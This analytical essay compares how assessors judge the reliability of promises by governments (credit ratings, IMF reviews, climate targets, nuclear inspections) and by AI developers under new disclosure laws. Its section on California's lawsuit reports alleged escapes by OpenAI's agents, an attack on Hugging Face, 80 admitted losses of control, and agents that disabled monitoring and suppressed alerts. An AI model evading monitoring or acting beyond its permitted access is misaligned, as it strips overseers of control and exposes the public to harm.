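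Most of this measures ability to pay. Willingness comes in mainly through the score for institutions, which reflects how predictable a government's policies are, how it handled past crises and how reliably its courts enforce contracts. It also reflects what the agency calls debt payment culture. An earlier version of the method, S&P Global Ratings' *Sovereign Rating Methodology* (2014), lists three warning signs:

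- The government has large, long-standing arrears on debts to other governments.
- People in public life question whether the country should repay what a previous government borrowed.
- The government has not materially changed its policies since its last default on commercial debt.

If analysts conclude from such signs that the payment culture is a risk, the country gets a 6 for institutions, and its rating cannot exceed BB+, one notch below investment grade. Citi's *Perspectives 2019 2020 Public Sector* reports the same signs and ceiling from the 2017 version.

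The ceiling stops strong finances from making up for doubts about a government's willingness to pay, which an average could hide. Suppose a country scores 2 in all five areas and its politicians then begin to call its debts illegitimate. If its institutions score worsens to 6, the first profile moves only from 2 to 4, and the second stays at 2.

The other two large agencies give past defaults a numerical weight. According to Citi, the number of years since a default accounted for 6.6% of Fitch's 18-factor model in 2019, and a default that year would have lowered a rating by more than two notches. Moody's looked back over 20 years and gave serial defaulters the worst score. S&P Global Ratings gives two reasons why one default makes another more likely. The economic decline that follows increases public mistrust, which makes it harder to agree on better policies, and a government that has already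 defaulted has less reputation to lose.

Rating agencies need little cooperation from governments, because they rely heavily on published statistics and their own forecasts. S&P Global Ratings states that it does not audit the information it receives. Analysts are supposed to be more cautious about countries that often revise their figures, but inaccurate figures can still mislead them. In February 2009 Greece had an A- rating. That October, a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of national income, not 3.7%, and Greece defaulted in 2012.

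S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the share of governments that defaulted on foreign-currency debt within a given time of holding each rating, using data from 1975 to 2024.

| Rating | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA and AA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| BBB | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
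| BB | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.1% | 12.8% |
| B | 2.6% | 17.4% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| CCC and CC | 31.3% | 49.2% | 60.7% | 64.6% |

The agency's ratings rank governments well by their risk of default. Governments rated CCC or CC held about 2% of all ratings but accounted for 52% of the defaults in the following year. The agency summarises the ranking's accuracy with a Gini ratio, which would be 0 if ratings were no better than chance and 1 if every default came from the lowest-rated governments. The ratio averages 0.90 over one year, 0.77 over five years and 0.71 over ten.

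Ratings are most accurate just before a default partly because agencies downgrade a government step by step as its troubles become obvious. Cyprus was rated A+ three years before its 2013 default and BB+ one year before. The figures for the higher grades also rest on very few cases, and every default in the A row came from Greece, Cyprus or Barbados.

The table is weak evidence about willingness because it counts defaults without separating governments that could not pay from those that chose not to. The agencies could have achieved most of this accuracy by measuring ability alone. Ecuador is a better test of willingness. In December 2008 it stopped paying some bonds that President Rafael Correa called illegitimate, although it had enough money to pay them. A year earlier its rating had been B-. About 2.6% of governments rated in the B range default within a year, so the rating indicated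 some danger but far less than the actual risk. Correa had campaigned against the debt before taking office, so anyone following Ecuadorian politics had good reason to expect a default.

Russia's default in April 2022 is the only one on the agency's list by a government that had an investment-grade rating a year earlier. After Russia invaded Ukraine, American sanctions blocked its dollar payments. A judgement about a government's ability and willingness to pay can therefore fail because a third party intervenes.

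Repeated defaults are weaker evidence of a government's unwillingness to pay when they belong to the same crisis. Between 1999 and 2024, 29 of the governments that the agency rated defaulted, half of them more than once, which suggests that governments that default tend to do so again. But Argentina's foreign-currency defaults of August 2019, December 2019 and April 2020 were all part of one crisis. An analyst who counted them as three separate decisions would be too confident in judging Argentina's willingness to pay.

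S&P Global Ratings also counts some debt renegotiations as defaults. In March 2024 Argentina offered to exchange peso bonds due that year for new ones maturing between 2025 and 2028. It had not missed a payment, but S&P recorded a default because it thought Argentina would probably have failed to pay if creditors had refused. A government therefore cannot avoid a recorded default by renegotiating just before it fails to pay.

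Developing countries increasingly criticise the credit rating agencies. They complain, with some justification, that a downgrade raises a government's borrowing costs and so makes the default it warns of more likely. As a result, the agencies' published record somewhat overstates their foresight, though nobody knows by how much.

### Reform programmes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, can make a borrower show some willingness to reform before lending. The IMF and the government agree on a programme of reforms, and the IMF may insist on *prior actions*, which the government must take before the IMF's board approves the loan. Typical examples are passing a budget and raising the price of subsidised fuel. The IMF then pays in instalments. Before each one, its staff review whether the government has kept to numerical limits, such as a cap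 on borrowing, and how far it has got with other reforms. If the government has broken a limit, the payment stops unless the board grants a waiver.

The IMF's monitoring of its loans requires much more cooperation from a government than a credit rating does. The government must supply figures regularly, and a written agreement defines how to calculate each one so that neither side can change the measure afterwards. A borrower that gives false figures may have to return the money. But the IMF can still miss what a government deliberately hides. In April 2016 it suspended support for Mozambique after learning of more than $1 billion in state-backed loans that the government had not disclosed.

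Prior actions are costly signals, but a government can reverse many of them. It might raise fuel prices in March, receive the first payment in April and cut prices again before an election in June. Governments almost always complete prior actions, but this is very weak evidence of their commitment, because the board doesn't approve a loan until the actions are complete.

Staged payments give a government less and less reason to comply as the programme goes on. Suppose the Fund agrees to lend $3 billion in 12 equal instalments, and missing a review would end the programme. The government risks losing the whole $3 billion at the first review but only $250 million at the last. If it considers the political damage from a reform equivalent to losing $400 million, money alone is reason enough to carry out the reform early in the programme but not at the end. Complying at the last review is therefore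 better evidence of the government's own willingness than complying at the first.

Argentina passed its early IMF reviews but then failed to keep up its debt payments. In 2018 the IMF approved the largest loan in its history, which grew to about $57 billion, and it paid out roughly $44 billion as Argentina completed four reviews, the last in July 2019. In August the opposition won a nationwide primary election by a wide margin, investors pulled out their money, and the government postponed payments on its short-term debt before the end of the month. The IMF had based its reviews on the actions of a government that voters removed later that year.

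Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, examined whether outsiders could have predicted which governments would reform. They studied 220 programmes in which the World Bank lent money in return for policy changes. The Bank's own evaluators had judged whether each programme succeeded. Dollar and Svensson compared these judgements with political conditions in the borrowing country and with the effort the Bank put in.

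The most important variables were political, namely whether voters had elected the government, how long the leader had been in power, how stable politics remained during the programme, and how ethnically divided the country was. Elected governments were more likely to succeed, and long-serving leaders were less likely to. Some measures of the Bank's effort, such as staff time spent on preparation and supervision, were also correlated with success or failure. But the Bank could have spent more time on a programme because it was already in trouble. After allowing for this reverse influence, Dollar and Svensson found no relationship between the Bank's effort and the result. They concluded that donors should "identify reformers not … create them".

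The political variables predicted the right outcome for roughly three-quarters of the programmes. About a third of the Bank's adjustment loans failed, so predicting success every time would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The variables therefore eliminated perhaps one error in four, and they did so for the same programmes used to fit the model, which is easier than predicting new ones. The improvement is still useful, given that it came from a handful of facts that anyone could look up before a loan was signed.

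*What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues, 2003) reached a similar conclusion from a study of 170 IMF programmes from the 1990s. Powerful interest groups, unstable politics and weak bureaucracies made governments less likely to carry out their programmes, while the Fund's effort and the number of conditions made little difference.

Lenders do not always act on such evidence. Easterly (2004) studied countries that received repeated adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank. He tried to account for the fact that struggling countries ask for more loans, and found no improvement in policies or growth. If a borrower can miss its targets and still get another loan, a review is a weak test of its commitment. The lender may also keep lending because a country that receives no new money may be unable to repay its old loans.

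### Climate pledges

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set their own targets for greenhouse-gas emissions and update them every five years. They have to report their emissions, but the agreement has no penalty for missing a target. Most current targets are for 2030 or 2035. Many governments have also promised to reach net zero around 2050, when most of the politicians who made the promises will have retired. A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

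In *Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed 829 diplomats and scientists who work on climate policy. The experts rated how ambitious different countries' pledges were and how likely those countries were to keep them, and gave their views on why governments comply.

According to the experts, the governments with the most ambitious pledges were also the most likely to keep them. Europe scored highest on both ambition and credibility, while the United States scored poorly on credibility. The quality and stability of a country's political institutions explained much of the difference. The link between ambition and credibility seems to contradict the finding from treaties that deeper commitments are harder to sustain. But governments choose their own climate targets, so those with stable institutions and public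 support may have felt able to promise more. The experts may also have rated Europe higher on everything because they had a good general opinion of it.

Rogelj and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility Gap in Net-zero Climate Targets Leaves World at High Risk*, used documents and emissions projections to assess 35 net-zero targets against three criteria: whether the target was legally binding, whether the government had published a credible plan for reaching it, and whether existing policies would reduce emissions over the following decade. They then rated their confidence in each target as "higher", "lower" or "much lower".

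About 90% of the targets, including those of China and the United States, fell into the two lower classes. The European Union, Britain and New Zealand were among the few in the highest class. These classes make a large difference to climate forecasts. The researchers' central estimate of warming this century was below 2°C if every government kept its promise, and above 2.5°C if governments did no more than their existing policies required.

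Neither approach needs a government's cooperation beyond what it already publishes, and neither has been properly tested, because the main deadlines are still years away. Some early evidence supports the assessors. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The experts were right to doubt American promises while an administration committed to them was in office, since a change of government had already taken the country out of the agreement once.

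New Zealand is evidence on the other side. It had a legally binding target, a plan and a rating of higher confidence, but in October 2025 its government announced that it would weaken the part of the target that covers methane. Most of the country's methane comes from farming, a powerful industry there. A parliament can amend its own laws, so a legally binding target depends on continued political support. Similarly, in December 2011, when Canada was far from meeting its target under the earlier Kyoto Protocol and had a year left, it announced that it would withdraw.

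Interim targets can help outsiders judge whether a government will act. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, and an independent committee reports on progress every year. Britain met its first three limits, covering 2008 to 2022, although a recession and a pandemic made that easier. An assessor has to allow for such events, because meeting a limit when factories close does not show that a government would accept higher heating bills.

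### Arms control

In arms control, assessors have to detect cheating by governments that may be working hard to hide it. States usually begin by declaring what they have. Inspectors check the declaration on the ground, and other governments compare it with their own satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, does the most developed work of this kind. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material and keep accounts of it. Inspectors audit the records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor what happens between visits.

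If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, it should have 105 kg at the end. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 0.4 kg is measurement error or theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so a difference this small is not alarming. But if a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg a year and inspectors can measure that flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

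These checks cover only declared material, so they can miss undeclared work, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice. They can also take samples from walls and soil, which laboratories test for microscopic particles left by nuclear work. For a state with only the basic agreement, the agency can conclude that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state that also has the protocol in force, it may conclude that *all* nuclear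 material did, but only after it has looked for undeclared activity and found no sign of any. This second conclusion can still be wrong, because inspectors could miss a secret plant.

Inspectors began to uncover North Korea's deception by comparing evidence from several sources. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory analysis of the IAEA's samples suggested several separations, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste sites. The samples and images gave the agency its grounds for asking to inspect the sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach.

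Satellites can sometimes establish a treaty breach without the cooperation of the government responsible. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted it in 1989. But a building that large is unusually easy to photograph. The Soviet Union also ran a vast biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing a treaty banning such weapons, and other governments could not prove it from outside.

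Intelligence from other governments carries its own risks, because those governments choose what to share. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA received documents from the United States that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts soon found they were forged. Inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme, and they turned out to be right. Western intelligence services misjudged Iraq partly because they interpreted its behaviour in light of its past deceptions.

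### Compliance and intention

Even a perfect inspection shows only what a state has done so far. From 2016 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits in its 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, and in July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. The earlier reports were accurate, but Iran had complied in return for sanctions relief, so anyone forecasting its behaviour would also have had to forecast an American election.

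A state may also comply with an agreement because the agreement's limits do not yet restrict it. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its navy to 35% of the size of Britain's. Ships took years to build, so the German fleet was still well below the limit when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. An observer counting German ships would have seen four years of compliance but learned almost nothing about what Germany would do once it could exceed the limit.

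In *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo (2014) investigated what governments look at when they judge another state's intentions. She used archives and intelligence reports to study how Britain assessed Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration assessed the Soviet Union, and how the Reagan administration assessed the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. She compared possible indicators, including the other side's military strength, its military doctrine, and costly actions such as withdrawing troops or signing a treaty that allowed intrusive inspections.

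Political leaders and intelligence services relied on different evidence. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from private meetings, and interpreted it in line with what they already believed. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to measure. Neither group consistently used costly actions as evidence in the way theory recommends. Officials in the same government could also disagree about what the same action meant. Yarhi-Milo calls this pattern *selective attention*.

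Relying on personal impressions can be dangerous. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Germany occupied what was left of the Czech lands. Ronald Reagan also trusted his impressions, formed over several summits with Gorbachev, but he was closer to the truth than many American analysts. He came to believe that Soviet aims had changed while they were still pointing to the size of the Soviet arsenal.

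Yarhi-Milo set out to explain how observers reach their judgements, not to measure their accuracy, and three cases, all involving great powers, could not establish whether meetings or missile counts are the better guide. But her findings do suggest where an assessment is likely to go wrong. An organisation tends to treat whatever it can measure well as the answer to the question it was asked. Arsenals change slowly, and the same missile can serve a cautious government or an aggressive one, so an intelligence service that counts missiles may be late to notice a change of intentions. Someone who has spent hours with a persuasive leader may instead see a change that hasn't happened.

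As a precaution, analysts can decide in advance which actions would change their assessment. In 1985, an analyst assessing Soviet intentions might have listed a withdrawal from Afghanistan, inspections on Soviet soil and large cuts to the forces facing western Europe. By the end of 1988 Gorbachev had begun the withdrawal, accepted inspections in a treaty and announced the cuts. The analyst could have used the list to measure the change without relying on Gorbachev's charm or the number of Soviet tanks.

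### What the four practices have in common

The most useful evidence in all four fields is how a promiser behaved when keeping its word was painful. Ten years of debt payments during an oil boom are weaker evidence than one payment during a recession. Past conduct is also more informative when the same people and institutions are still in charge, so rating analysts ask whether policy has changed since the last default.

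Assessors also look for people inside the country who could stop the government from keeping its promise, or punish it for breaking it. Opposition voters ended Argentina's programme, and farmers had an interest in weakening New Zealand's methane target. Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Naming and Shaming as a Strategy for Enforcing the Paris Agreement*, surveyed climate experts again and found that the experts expected public criticism to work best in countries with good institutions and worried citizens. An assessor therefore needs to know who would gain from a breach, who would object, and which of them is likely to be in power when the promise falls due.

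Finally, all four fields divide a large promise into smaller tests. Bondholders expect regular interest payments, the IMF holds reviews, Britain sets five-year limits on emissions, and nuclear inspectors keep returning. Frequent tests give early warning and build up a record, but how much a good record proves depends on why the government passed the tests.

Suppose an assessor gives a government a 40% chance of being reliable. A reliable government passes each small test 95% of the time, and an unreliable one 80% of the time. If the government passes eight tests in a row, the chance that it is reliable rises to about 73%. Now suppose that half of all unreliable governments would deliberately pass every small test and break only the final, politically difficult promise. After the same eight passes, the chance that the government is reliable is only about 43%. The assessor needs some tests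 that are nearly as politically difficult as the final promise to tell such a government apart from a reliable one.

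## How a company's voluntary disclosure differs from a state's cooperation

Methods for judging governments need adjusting before anyone applies them to AI developers. A state that signs a treaty usually takes on a legal duty to cooperate, but no court can have its ministries searched. A developer that publishes a safety pledge often takes on no legal duty, but courts in the country where it operates can demand its documents and question its staff.

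### Six differences

Japan has to account to international inspectors for its plutonium because it signed a treaty, and each new Japanese government inherits that duty. Google's duty to explain how it manages risk came from the pledge it signed in Seoul, which let companies withhold sensitive commercial details. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes another clause, which says companies should share what they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". Google therefore still chooses what its own government sees.

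Outsiders can compel a company much more easily than they can compel a state. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that a court can enforce (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A court cannot enforce a public request, such as the one 15 states made to OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). When North Korea turned away nuclear inspectors in 1993, nobody could subpoena it. The UN Security Council called on it to reconsider, but it still did not open the disputed sites.

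Outsiders can observe some conduct without the consent of the state or company involved. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. In 2025 an environmental group flew over xAI's data centre in Memphis and used thermal images to count the gas turbines running there. But the nuclear test was the act that other governments wanted to prevent, whereas a busy data centre could be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Belfield argued that a cluster drawing a gigawatt would make economic sense only for a very large training run. Such high power use becomes a less reliable sign of training as more people use AI, because serving them also takes a lot of power.

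States usually get something specific in return for cooperating. Libya let American and British experts remove its weapons equipment in 2004, and the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya that year. The AI company Mistral got much less for signing the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI in 2025. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

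Refusing can also have few consequences for a company. Meta declined to sign the same code and kept offering its products in Europe, although the law behind the code still applied to it. By contrast, when Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. A state can also suffer far less for refusing, as North Korea's case shows.

A company can often change its promise without anyone else's agreement, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A state can leave most treaties too, but it generally has to give the other parties notice. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so Russia had time to respond.

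A few company promises now work more like treaties. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California in 2025 to get approval for its corporate restructuring. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. A company cannot normally change a binding agreement without the other party's consent, so an assessor should trust these terms more than the same words in a blog post.

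### When silence is bad news

If a developer publishes nothing about a safety test, or a state keeps inspectors out, the assessor has to decide what the silence means. Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, showed in separate papers in 1981 that under certain conditions it means the worst. Applied to a promiser, their argument has four premises:

- The promiser knows the facts, and outsiders know that it does.
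- It can prove the facts at no cost, and it cannot pass off a lie as proof.
- It wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible.
- Outsiders understand all this and draw the sensible conclusion from silence.

Imagine five companies whose models have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Outsiders know the scores but not which company has which. If all five stay silent, outsiders treat each one as average, a 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 therefore gain by publishing. The three that remain silent now average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes. Only the worst company is still silent, and everyone can work out that its score is 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

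The process stops early if publishing loses a company the equivalent of 1.2 points, perhaps because its rivals learn something useful. The company with a 5 still publishes, since a net 3.8 beats the average of 3. The other four then average 2.5, so the company with a 4 publishes for a net 2.8. The remaining three average 2, but the company with a 3 would net only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent along with the two less safe companies. An outsider who assumed that all three scored 1 would be wrong about two of them.

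In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the first premise by letting outsiders be unsure whether the firm had any information. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each safety level from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has run the test. A company that hasn't run it cannot easily prove that it has no result. The tested companies that scored 5, 4 and 3 publish, for the same reason as before. The five untested companies, which average 3, stay silent, and so do the two that scored 1 and 2. These seven average about 2.6, so the company that scored 2 is better off saying nothing. Only two of the seven, or 29%, are hiding a bad result.

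A company's silence about an AI safety test is usually only weak evidence of a bad result. Outsiders often do not know whether the company ran the test, and publishing the result might help an attacker or tell competitors when the model will launch. Belfield notes that companies may regard even the dates of a training run, the computing power they expect to use and the abilities they expect to see as commercially sensitive. A company may also have a reason to publish a result that worries safety assessors, because it may attract customers who want a very capable model.

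An assessor can learn more from a company's later silence by getting the company to announce its tests in advance. Belfield proposes that companies could disclose, before training begins, which internal and external groups will test the model and how long they will have. If a company announces in March that a named laboratory will spend six weeks on a biological-weapons test, and no result has appeared by September, then either the company cancelled the test or it is withholding information, and an assessor would want to know which.

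A state that refuses inspectors has fewer innocent explanations than a company that withholds information. Outsiders know that the state knows what is in the building. It may have lawful military secrets there, but inspection agreements often let a state cover unrelated equipment. If it rejects even a visit on those terms, the refusal is much stronger evidence that it is hiding a violation.

That inference can also fail, as it did with Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Saddam Hussein had no stockpiles of banned weapons to hide, but American investigators concluded after the war that he had stayed ambiguous partly so that Iran would think he might have them. The third premise did not hold, because he wanted to convince others that he was disarmed without reassuring Iran.

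A state's refusal to admit inspectors can be much stronger evidence of a problem than a company's silence. Suppose an assessor starts with a 40% chance that the hidden facts are bad in each case. If 90% of states with something to hide would refuse inspectors, and 15% of other states would, then by Bayes' rule a refusal raises the chance to 80%. If 95% of companies with a bad result would stay silent, and 60% of other companies would, silence raises it to only 51%.

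### What the law can compel

Legislators can repair the premises that fail by requiring companies to test, so that they can no longer claim to have no result, and by letting them file results confidentially with a regulator, so that disclosure does them less harm. The American federal government has mostly left both testing and disclosure to the companies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but expressly rules out any mandatory licence. They add that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether it covers the model.

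The EU, California and New York have gone further.

| Law | In force | What a large developer must provide | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 | On request, technical documents, other information needed to check compliance, and access to the model, including source code | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, notice of serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
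| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The European Commission's powers are the closest of the three to an inspector's because it can ask its own questions. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The maximum fine for giving it misleading information is the same as for refusing to answer. A developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to affect a decision about a single product. EU lawmakers postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses in 2026 but left these powers in place. However, developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply with the Act.

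Under SB 53, California mostly receives documents that the developer writes. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about doing so. An assessor can therefore treat a sentence in the framework as a legal duty for as long as it remains there. The developer can still withdraw a promise by changing the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

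SB 53 also defines a serious incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, but a break-in that only exposed data might not count unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law is similar in design and adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed voluntary certification for AI developers, so one that preferred secrecy would not have to apply. The state would license private organisations to certify applicants, and a certified developer would get some protection in lawsuits over harm from its model. Like Libya, the developer would get something specific in return for opening itself to outside assessment.

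In California and New York, developers write their own filings. Illinois's audit law addresses this weakness by having an auditor who can compare the filings with evidence inside the company. If NPR was right that no law yet required outside evaluators in autumn 2026, Illinois's audit requirement had not begun by then. The audits' value will depend on who picks the auditor and whether the public can read the report.

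### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also used much older laws to seek the facts. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other escapes by the company's agents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

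The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Outsiders can rarely verify whether a developer has followed its own rules, so a court's finding either way would be useful to an assessor. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges OpenAI's conduct was an unfair or deceptive business practice and that its testing endangers the public enough to count as a nuisance. The state is seeking court orders to change that conduct, any profits OpenAI made from it, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far higher if the court counted every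 customer who read a misleading statement. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could be a much heavier burden than the penalties.

The episode also shows that a company can answer a subpoena narrowly and leave the state to decide whether to go to court for the rest. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major developer had identified. OpenAI did at least admit the 80 losses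 of control to the state.

A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other, require written answers under oath and question witnesses, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. California could ask for the full log of incidents, the warnings that staff sent before the July attack, and messages about why testing continued. An assessor judging OpenAI's willingness to keep costly commitments needs these records most, and none of the tasks given to OpenAI's embedded evaluators requires them. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which gives OpenAI's employees a way to speak without going through their managers.

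The public may still see little of this. A judge can keep trade secrets under seal, OpenAI can withhold its lawyers' advice, and the two sides could settle before a trial. But a settlement could require regular reports to the state, which would help an assessor more than a one-off payment.

The suit may also discourage disclosure. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises are deceptive by citing the company's own report that agents inside it had disabled monitoring and suppressed alerts. Other developers may conclude that prosecutors could use their disclosures against them, and publish less. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem, and American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA generally escape a penalty. A similar rule for AI incidents would make reporting less legally risky, though it should not cover a developer that had ignored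 earlier warnings.

### Developers that bargain like states

One objection to the comparison is that the largest developers already resemble states. They guard their models' weights much as governments guard military secrets, and governments increasingly negotiate with them as equals. According to Tanner and colleagues, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026. A month later, a commission organised through the UN's telecommunications agency held its first meeting. Its members included heads of government and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

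Governments also depend on the revenue these companies bring in, which gives officials a reason to go easy on them. The L.A. Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

This objection is right that officials may be unwilling to use their powers, but they still have them. California sued OpenAI despite the money, and OpenAI cannot expel the state's lawyers as a government can expel inspectors. Governments also have bargaining power as customers. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, but there the government is using its leverage to loosen companies' restrictions. An assessor should therefore look at whether officials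 have used a legal power against a company of this size, and what they wanted.

### When a state promises for its companies

Bargaining power matters even more if a government promises other governments that its companies will slow down. Japan made such a promise in 1981, when it agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. Its trade ministry gave each carmaker a quota, and American officials could check compliance by counting the cars as they arrived. Nobody can count training runs that way, so an assessor of an AI slowdown would have to judge whether the government wanted the slowdown, whether it could control the companies, and what the companies were doing in their data centres.

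The United States and China have not promised each other anything like this. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which commit them only to exchange views on risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not specified when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share. Without those details, an assessor could not identify a breach.

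By November the US and China had begun the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose remarks were reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by the American state-funded broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes a more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human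 control. An assessor would struggle to hold either government to a promise that they describe differently.

The evidence that either government wants a slowdown is weak. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. His administration was also tightening China's access to AI chips. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Both governments would then expect to lose a lot by slowing down, as a company does when a rival is close behind.

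Each government would have to impose a slowdown as well as want one. The June executive order gives the US government no power to stop a training run. The administration has put export controls on Anthropic's models, but a company barred from selling abroad can still train a more powerful model at home. China already requires companies to register many public chatbots before launch, so it has more practice in controlling releases, but that doesn't show that it could, or would, stop a strategically important company from training a model in private.

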